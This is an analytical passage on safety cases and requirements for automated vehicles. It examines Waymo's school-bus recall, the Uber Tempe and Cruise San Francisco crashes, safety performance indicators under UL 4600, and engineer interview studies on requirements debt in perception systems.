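Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a defect. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After this change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

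The software thus had two rules for the same bus, to stay stopped for it and not to hold it up. These rules conflict only if the software identifies the car as an obstruction. According to Waymo, the features were already in the software, but the behaviour appeared only with the August release. The older version therefore relied on the unstated premise that the prediction software would not report a waiting car as an obstruction. Engineers could have improved the prediction method by every measure of prediction and still broken this premise.

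A trace link would not have helped much, because it would have connected the school-bus law to the software that recognises buses and stop arms, and that software may have worked perfectly. A linking argument would have had to include every part that can make a stopped car move again, including the part that predicts other road users' intentions.

### From the first event to the recall

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known event with this cause. In October, engineers found the fault while analysing an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses. On 30 October a committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed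 it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

That was eight weeks after the first event. In the meantime, a video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) confirms that the agency opened its investigation because of a media report. The agency did not learn of the case through mandatory crash reports because there was no crash. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October, reasoning that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

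The school district in Austin had better information, because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. By 20 November it had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district demanded that Waymo stop driverless operation from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall.

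Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which needed to visit a garage because they all already had the new software. The software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This change strengthens the assurance argument because the duty to stay stopped no longer depends on an accurate prediction.

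The stated cause explains only part of the record. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, so at least seven of the 19 passes in Austin must have had another cause or none that Waymo had identified. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

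The violations in Austin continued after Waymo announced the fix in a letter of 5 November. The district counted five more, though some may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the fix. Such a delay can't explain the later violations. FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), dated the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

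In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Such a session can reveal a light that the cameras handle badly, but it is too short to show that violations are rare. Even 240 flawless runs, one every minute, would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.25%.

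The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the event of 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car approaching the bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

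The August fault played no visible part here. The car stopped correctly and sent the right question to a remote agent, but it acted on the agent's wrong answer. In an assurance case, the remote agent is therefore also a component and needs its own requirement. As an invented example, suppose Waymo allowed one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses and allotted half of that risk to remote assistance. If the cars request help in 2% of encounters, agents may wrongly answer "No" to at most one request in 400. If they did so once in 100 requests, remote assistance alone would cause illegal passes at twice the total allowed rate.

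Waymo could also change the design to depend less on the agent. For example, the car could stay stopped whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, regardless of the agent's answer. This would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a bus with a broken arm, but that is a much smaller problem than a car driving past children.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, one of them right behind the Waymo car. Human drivers often break this law, and Austin's cameras record about 7,000 violations a year. In *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, CBS News quoted Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as confident that the company's cars do better than humans around school buses. He may be right, but the published counts aren't enough to check, because a comparison also needs the number of stopped buses each group met, which neither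 Waymo nor the district has published.

The district's police instead compared Waymo with individual people, about 98% of whom did not receive a second citation in the same semester as their first. This is a little unfair to Waymo, whose fleet drives far more than any one person. Still, a fleet differs from a population of drivers because all its cars run the same software. They all repeat a fault until the company repairs it, but a successful repair reaches every car in two weeks.

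### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the fix failed, and Waymo states that it has received no citations since March 2026.

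The cars could have improved even if most incidents came after the fix. The fault was active for about eight school weeks before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards could be several times as long. The fleet also grew, and by early 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, twice as many as in October. If there were three times as many school weeks and twice the miles, the cars would meet six times as many buses. Violations per bus could then fall by more than half with most incidents still coming after the fix.

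But Waymo had declared the defect in the recall report repaired, which is a stronger claim than a lower rate. The NTSB's investigation is also still open. When it began in January 2026, the agency expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

### How an average hides a breach

When asked about the school buses, a Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company's cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, 2026). By then, the school district's cameras had recorded 22 illegal passes, with children visible in seven of them. Both statements can be true, because how the cars behave around school buses has little effect on their average injury rate.

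Peña has spoken of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Suppose that the fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses with active signals in a week, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 ends with a serious injury. Both numbers are invented. At 4 million miles a week, the crash rates from the table above give 0.86 serious crashes a week for human drivers and 0.044 for Waymo.

| Stopped buses that the cars pass | Illegal passes a week | Added serious crashes a week | Reduction compared with human drivers |
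|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 94.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.0005 | 94.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.005 | 94.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 0.05 | 89.0% |
| All | 5,000 | 0.5 | 36% |

A fleet that ignored every school bus would still have a third fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At five illegal passes a week, the fleet would cause one additional serious crash in about 38 years, too few to detect in the crash data. Common situations such as junctions and rear-end collisions dominate the average, and Waymo's cars do very well in them.

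There are two reasons to take the illegal passes seriously, even though they add little harm in the table. First, the estimate of one injury in 10,000 passes is a guess, and it depends on children and other drivers behaving as they do now. Children step out in front of a school bus because they expect traffic to stop. If robotaxis made this expectation less reliable, the risk per pass could rise. Second, the law doesn't let drivers offset one duty against another, so a person who has driven carefully for 30 years still gets a fine for illegally passing a school bus.

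Regulators have a similar difficulty. UN and European Union rules for automated vehicles take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found it unclear how a developer could account for anything beyond net accident statistics.

The comparison with a human driver can also leave out part of the driver's duty, such as choosing a safe speed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. As Blad reported, Waymo stated that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model starts when the child appears and takes the 17 mph speed as given, but a more careful driver might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is also investigating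 how the cars are supposed to behave near schools when children are arriving.

### Safety performance indicators and UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a developer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, but it sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't prescribe any technology. It also includes long lists of topics the developer must consider in the case, to reduce the chance of missing one.

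It proposes safety performance indicators (SPIs) as the remedy for a case that goes wrong in service. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, like those Denney and colleagues attach to claims about their taxiing aircraft. An SPI that crosses its threshold casts doubt on one particular claim, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas ordinary performance figures show how well a product is doing overall.

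For school buses, one could look like this:

- **Claim:** when a school bus displays active stop signals, the car stops and doesn't pass the bus until the signals end.
- **Indicator:** the number of illegal passes per week, with the number of stopped buses that the fleet met.
- **Threshold:** three passes in one week, for a fleet that meets 5,000 stopped buses a week and has a target of one pass in 10,000.
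- **Response:** the cars avoid streets with school buses at school hours until engineers have found the cause and tested a repair.

At the target rate, the fleet would commit 0.5 violations a week on average and reach the threshold by chance in about 1.4% of weeks, or once in 70 weeks. If a new release raised the rate to one in 1,000, the fleet would average five violations a week and have an 88% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week. With this indicator, the developer would need about a week to detect a problem that the serious-injury rate would not reveal in decades. Engineers would still investigate every violation, because the threshold only determines when the developer has to change where or how the cars drive.

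The developer needs a source for the count besides the car's own software, because a car that fails to see a stop arm will drive past the bus and record nothing unusual. The second source could be people who review a sample of recordings, or cameras on the buses. The school district's bus cameras served this purpose in Austin, but Waymo's cars also drive in places where buses have no cameras.

The same method gives indicators for components lower in the argument. One indicator could be the number of times the software decides to move out of the way of a school bus with active signals. This number should be zero, and a developer can check it in simulation before a release, using recordings of earlier encounters. Another could be how often remote agents answer wrongly, measured by sending them questions the company already knows the answers to. The first indicator would have been directly relevant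 to the fault of August 2025, and the second to the event of 12 January.

Waymo evidently monitors the rate of such events, because an increase in that rate led its engineers to the fault. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo had set a threshold for the rate, or whether crossing it would have required the company to act before the repair was ready. The cars kept driving at school hours throughout the eight weeks.

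### Aurora's claim tree

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, took a different approach to openness in 2021 by publishing its Safety Case Framework, a tree of claims. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, they are fail-safe when something breaks, the company continuously improves them, they are resilient against misuse and attack, and the company is trustworthy.

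Aurora's tree divides each of these further, and readers can look for missing topics. Waymo's papers explain its method in detail but do not arrange its claims in a tree like this. However, Salay and colleagues, who developed ISCaP, found that the lowest claims in Aurora's tree are about process rather than the product. For example, a process claim might be that engineers have specified and tested the performance of the perception software, while a product claim would be that this software misses at most a certain share of stopped vehicles at a certain distance.

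If a process claim is true, the engineers did the work, but their specification may still have been too weak. A process claim also contains no number that could be used to calculate a crash rate higher in the tree, as ISCaP does for a stopped car. A claim such as "we have identified the applicable traffic laws and tested the vehicle against them" could have been true of Waymo in August 2025 and remained true while its cars drove past stopped school buses.

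A complete case needs process claims as well as product claims. A company can't measure hazards that nobody has thought of, but a good process makes it more likely that somebody will think of them. Process claims also stay valid longer, since a new release changes a detector's miss rate but not necessarily how engineers test it. The case needs them, too, to justify the choice of numbers in the product claims.

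### What outsiders cannot see

Neither Waymo nor Aurora has published the component requirements that its assurance case relies on. For Waymo's duty to stop for school buses, an outside reviewer would need the tolerated rate of missed stop signals, the rate at which the prediction software wrongly reports an obstruction, the tolerated error rate of remote agents, and how often the cars consult those agents. With these numbers, the reviewer could at least estimate how often a car would illegally pass a stopped school bus, and compare that estimate with the violations the cameras recorded. Aurora has also not published the evidence that supports its public claims.

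Companies have some good reasons for keeping such figures private. Competitors could learn from them, and a tolerated error rate looks terrible in the press or in court, even if it is far lower than the human rate. Figures for one software version may also be out of date within months. Showing the figures to an independent assessor under a confidentiality agreement can solve part of this problem, but the public then has to trust the assessor's judgement.

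NHTSA's filing for the November 2026 query lists eight citations from the Austin school district but marks the manufacturer's count of incidents and the total as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny. The public therefore knows that most of the incidents came after the fix, but not how many there were or how many school buses the cars encountered.

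## Two crashes traced back to missing requirements

Companies rarely publish their component requirements, but some can become public after a serious crash. After crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, investigators published records of what the software detected, predicted and did, accurate to fractions of a second. They found no failed sensor or computer in either car. In both cases the software had detected something where the victim was.

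### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a LiDAR scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. The distances below are estimates from the recorded speeds.

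| Seconds before impact | Distance | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | 75 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 75 to 50 m | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
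| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

The car was driving at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit her at 39 mph.

### Detected but not predicted

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal typical of its class. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and assumed the object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and so had no record of its movement. After each change, it therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object.

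The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to where she crossed, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. This change might not have been enough. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle and had her recent positions. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although at a normal walking pace she would have moved more than a metre sideways in that second. The software apparently gave more weight to the goal it had assigned her than to her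 movement.

When the radar first detected Herzberg, about 110 metres away, the car had enough room to stop gently. At 44 mph, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 2 m/s², about the rate Salay and colleagues used for a comfortable stop, needs 108 metres. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, with 48 metres left, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits if the brakes had responded at once.

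The detector therefore met the kind of requirement that engineers derived for the truck on the dry road, which was to report every obstacle by the time it is a stopping distance away. ISCaP's count of missed frames would have been close to zero. A test of classification would have found errors, but mistaking a bicycle for a vehicle looks harmless when the car has to avoid both. The error became dangerous in the prediction software, where each change of class erased the evidence that she was moving. Engineers who tested the detector and the prediction software separately could easily have overlooked this danger.

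Written as a claim, the missing requirement is that whenever somebody moves towards the car's path, anywhere in the ODD, the software predicts the crossing early enough for the car to stop within its braking limits. The design relied instead on people crossing only at crosswalks, an environment assertion in Jackson's sense that was false on this road.

### One second without braking

The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or a deceleration that changed by more than 5 m/s² per second. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and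 the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Removing the delay would not have helped much by itself. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the impact at 30 to 35 mph even without the delay, because the second limit lets the braking build up only slowly. If the car had braked at the full 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph.

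The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving the car. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

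Action suppression left the operator to handle the emergency, so she was a component with her own requirement. The claim was that she would take over in time whenever the software could not avoid a collision, which assumed that she was watching the road and needed no warning. But she had looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up one second before, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before.

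Even an attentive operator would hardly have had time to react in that one second. In a report on a later crash, published by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent cites response times of 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected hazards at night. To respond in time, an operator would have had to notice Herzberg before the software recognised the emergency. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have seen her in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

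### Uber's organisation

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The car was a prototype, and the NTSB accepted that such software has gaps. The test's safety therefore depended on something else covering those gaps, and at Uber that was mainly the operator.

The NTSB traced several contributing causes to the company's poor safety culture. Uber did not assess risks adequately, supervised its operators badly and did little about the complacency that sets in when automation usually works. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. On this trip, the operator had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one, and that the unit had no separate safety division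 or formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes.

Fixing either the technical or the organisational causes might have saved her. A second operator might have reacted in time even with the same software, and better prediction could have stopped the car even with a distracted operator. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. It closed the recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Another developer has acquired Uber's self-driving unit since the crash.

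### A robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned two reports on its crash of 2 October 2023. Exponent investigated the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company had dealt with regulators.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the first impact. The Nissan's driver fled.

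| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | Her body holds the car back, and its traction control reacts |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels' rotation and begins to stop the car |
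| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

### The collision in the next lane

The robotaxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, so the robotaxi did not slow down. The missing claim is that the robotaxi slows down when other road users are about to collide beside its path. Without such a requirement, the design relied on any collision in the next lane staying in that lane.

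Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, would have avoided hitting her. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. The published version has many redactions, so the explanation may be in a passage that Cruise withheld. Exponent argues more convincingly that a reasonable human driver, with a response time of 2 to 3 seconds, would probably have hit her too.

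*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) examines what the robotaxi did earlier, while the woman was walking through its lane. The car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to a surprise. California's traffic rules require drivers to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) shows that the agency was investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in the road.

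### Why the car pulled forward

After a collision, Cruise's collision detection software estimated the location and severity of the impact, then selected a response. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software reported a side impact, which it rated as less severe, so the car tried to pull over at the edge of the outermost lane.

To locate the impact, the software used the positions of objects it had tracked just before. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that the LiDAR scanners could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.

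The failure was in the component that estimated the woman's position. The software had mostly stopped classifying her as a pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, but a better classifier would not have changed the outcome, because Cruise's design treated any unclassified object as a possible person when it selected a response.

The pull-over also depended on a map error. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for pulling over. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car moved off after a twentieth of a second. With a correct map, the wrong impact location would probably have done no further harm.

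Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were in view of the left side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped because its software classified the uneven wheel rotation as a malfunction. Koopman notes that without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

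### A safe place to stop

The requirement to pull over after a collision is sensible in most cases, because a car standing in traffic may cause another crash or block an ambulance. Engineers call the aim a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is minimal. He also suggests that the heavy criticism Cruise had faced for stranded cars blocking streets may have encouraged a design that moved so quickly.

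Cruise's faulty requirement amounts to the claim that pulling over after a side impact is safer than staying still. It should have included the assumption that nobody is under the car or caught on it. The software had no direct check for this and relied on the location of the impact. Even an accurate location would be weak evidence, because a cyclist hit from the side can fall under a rear wheel.

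A safer claim is that after contact with anything that may be a person, the car stays still until its sensors or a remote agent confirm that nobody is under it or against it. Koopman makes a similar recommendation and considers a short wait for remote staff justified even if it holds up traffic. Such waits would be rare, since this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, although contacts with things like cones and bags would add some unnecessary stops. As in Waymo's school-bus recall, a rule for keeping traffic moving had taken priority over a reason to stay stopped.

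### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles a month after the crash. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect in general terms. After a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, the car might pull over when it should stay still. Cruise updated the collision detection software and stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

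The company did not explain how the new software determines whether the car should pull over. The software may locate impacts more accurately, or it may stop the car from pulling over when someone could be underneath. Only the second change would fix the faulty requirement. The recall report does not mention the map. In the version on NHTSA's standard form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the field for the cause contains only "NR".

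Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Even at once in 10 million miles, there was a 61% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision, so the fleet's record could give little warning. The rate is still substantial for a single fault. According to the benchmark on Waymo's website, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once in 4.7 million miles. If Cruise's cars were allowed serious crashes at that rate, this fault alone could account for up to almost half of them. The comparison is inexact because Cruise's estimate includes collisions that only risk serious injury, while the benchmark counts crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed.

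### Cruise's organisation

The best-documented organisational failures at Cruise came after the crash, so they can't have caused the injuries. Remote staff reported a minor collision. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. The company had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Managers focused on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact.

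By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The company's representatives did not mention it but relied on a video to show it, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

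Much less is known about Cruise's organisation before the crash, when engineers wrote and approved the pull-over requirement. Quinn Emanuel left safety processes out of its investigation, and Exponent did not review Cruise's safety systems or culture. Neither report has an equivalent of the NTSB's findings on Uber's risk assessment. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors and that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. He argues that Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early, apparently for business reasons, but this is his own inference.

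### The objection from hindsight

An investigator who calls a requirement missing should show that engineers could have derived it before the crash from information they had, in terms general enough to apply to other situations. After any crash, anyone can write a requirement that would have prevented it, such as "The car must not drag a person", but a correct requirement of this kind doesn't explain the crash. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick the one gap that mattered out of the thousands a design might have.

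The evidence for this is strong in Tempe. People commonly cross roads away from crosswalks, and this road had clear indications that they did so there. The median had four signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing and a brick pattern that looked like a path. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on about 500 feet of the road in one day, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If a tenth as many pedestrians were on that stretch on an ordinary day, each for two minutes and at times spread evenly over the day, the cars would have passed someone on foot there about 460 times, though not all of these people would have been crossing. The road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years, so Uber could not have identified the risk from crash statistics alone.

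The loss of tracking history was harder to foresee, because it involved two parts of the software that each worked as designed. But Uber could have searched its recordings for objects whose class kept changing. Herzberg's class changed at least half a dozen times in under five seconds. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This shows that a solution was technically possible, although a crash the developers already know about is a weak test of new software.

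Engineers could have found the faulty requirement without imagining the exact sequence in San Francisco, in which one car threw a pedestrian in front of another. Cruise employees called the events an "insane hypothetical", which was a fair description of that sequence. But engineers could have applied the HAZOP guide word "wrong value", which Dong and colleagues used for their underwater robot, to the reported location of an impact. If the reported location is "side" when the person is in front of the car, the car drives on with the person underneath. The same could happen to someone who has fallen in the road, with no other car involved.

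In its own investigation, Cruise took about three weeks to search its past driving data, run simulations and work out when the fault could recur. It could have done most of this work before the crash if somebody had asked when such a fault could occur. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

The case for the requirement to anticipate the Nissan's collision is weaker. Cruise's software had the information, but according to Exponent, some reasonable drivers would not have reacted to what was happening in the next lane. Engineers could have decided in advance that the car should respond to such collisions, but how early and how strongly it should respond is a matter of judgement, and braking for every near miss in the next lane would cause rear-end crashes.

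The objection still partly applies to the clearer gaps. A thorough hazard analysis can produce hundreds of entries like "wrong impact location", and engineers have to decide which ones deserve work. Cruise's analysis is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers overlooked the possibility of a person under the car or judged it too rare. They needed a more systematic search for hazards if they overlooked it, but if they judged it too rare, they needed the estimate of one collision in 10 to 100 million miles before the crash instead of three weeks after it.

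## What engineers in the car industry report

Cruise's hazard analysis is not public, and most companies keep their requirements documents private. Researchers studying how engineers write and trace requirements for learned perception therefore mostly have to ask the engineers. A group at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden has published several interview studies on this since 2023.

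### Requirements debt

Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. Most of the practitioners were engineers or architects at companies such as Volvo, Scania, Zenseact and Aptiv. The paper gives the number of companies as 13, but its list of interviewees names only 11. Each interview lasted about an hour, and Saeeda and Abraham sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into themes.

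Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save time now and cost more later. Requirements debt is the part of it that consists of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements. It builds up when the data, the model or the rules change and nobody updates the requirements and repeats the tests. Saeeda and Abraham put this down less to carelessness than to speed, since a team can retrain a model faster than it can revise the documents. These are some of the requirements that drift:

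| Requirement | Why it changes | What falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately and how far ahead the software predicts movement | New algorithms and retrained models | The written requirement, which no longer matches what the software does |
| Sensor resolution, range and field of view | New cameras, radars and LiDAR scanners | Calibration of the software that combines the sensors |
| Results in official safety tests | Countries adapt the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme | A common record of the versions for different markets |
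| Risk scores | New methods of risk analysis | Safety evidence that still uses the old scores |

Waymo's August 2025 release resembles the first row. It changed the prediction software, but the behaviour around school buses still depended on how the old version had worked.

The evidence for the different kinds of debt varies a lot. The interviewers asked about changing requirements, and the researchers later classified the answers as debt. For overdue re-verification, the only quotation is a remark that computing will move from binary to quantum, which doesn't show that anyone has skipped a test. Saeeda and Abraham write that requirements debt increases missed detections and false alarms, but they cite earlier literature and measured neither.

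### Four sets of interviews

Five earlier papers draw on three other sets of interviews. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) and *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) use the same seven group discussions. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with ten other people. *RE for AI in Practice* and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (both Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) use the third set.

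| Interviews | Participants | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2022 | 19, including product owners, system architects, AI engineers and a safety engineer | Three car makers, a supplier and an annotation company, all active in Sweden |
| Published in 2023 | 10, including function developers, a requirements engineer, a safety manager and two academics | Five companies in cars, telecoms, industrial cameras and computing |
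| 2024 to 2025 | 20, including experts in annotation, machine learning and quality | Six companies and four research organisations in Europe, including the UK |
| March to June 2025 | 16, mostly engineers and architects | 11 named companies and three research organisations |

In all four studies, the researchers asked prepared open questions and sorted the answers into themes. A problem that many interviewees mention is familiar to them, but the count doesn't show how often it occurs or whether it has hurt anyone. To show harm, researchers would have to trace a gap in the requirements to a failure on the road, as the NTSB did for the crash in Tempe, or compare the accident records of projects with and without the gap. The interviewers did neither. One interviewee came fairly close to describing such a link, reporting that missing features in a 3D annotation tool had led to errors about the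 drivable area in vehicle tests. Most of the other consequences that interviewees described were extra work and cost.

Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eric Knauss of the University of Gothenburg co-wrote all five earlier papers, and employees of the annotation company Kognic co-wrote three of them. Kognic would benefit if car makers spent more on annotation. The findings may still be right, but a study by a separate group in another country would add more evidence than another one from Gothenburg.

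### From the vehicle to a perception metric

Nearly all of the 19 participants in 2021–22 talked about breaking requirements down. One described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours, sketching an architecture that could meet it, and then dividing the limit among smaller and smaller parts. Another gets customer requirements that amount to never missing a pedestrian, and breaks them down until each component has a feasible requirement.

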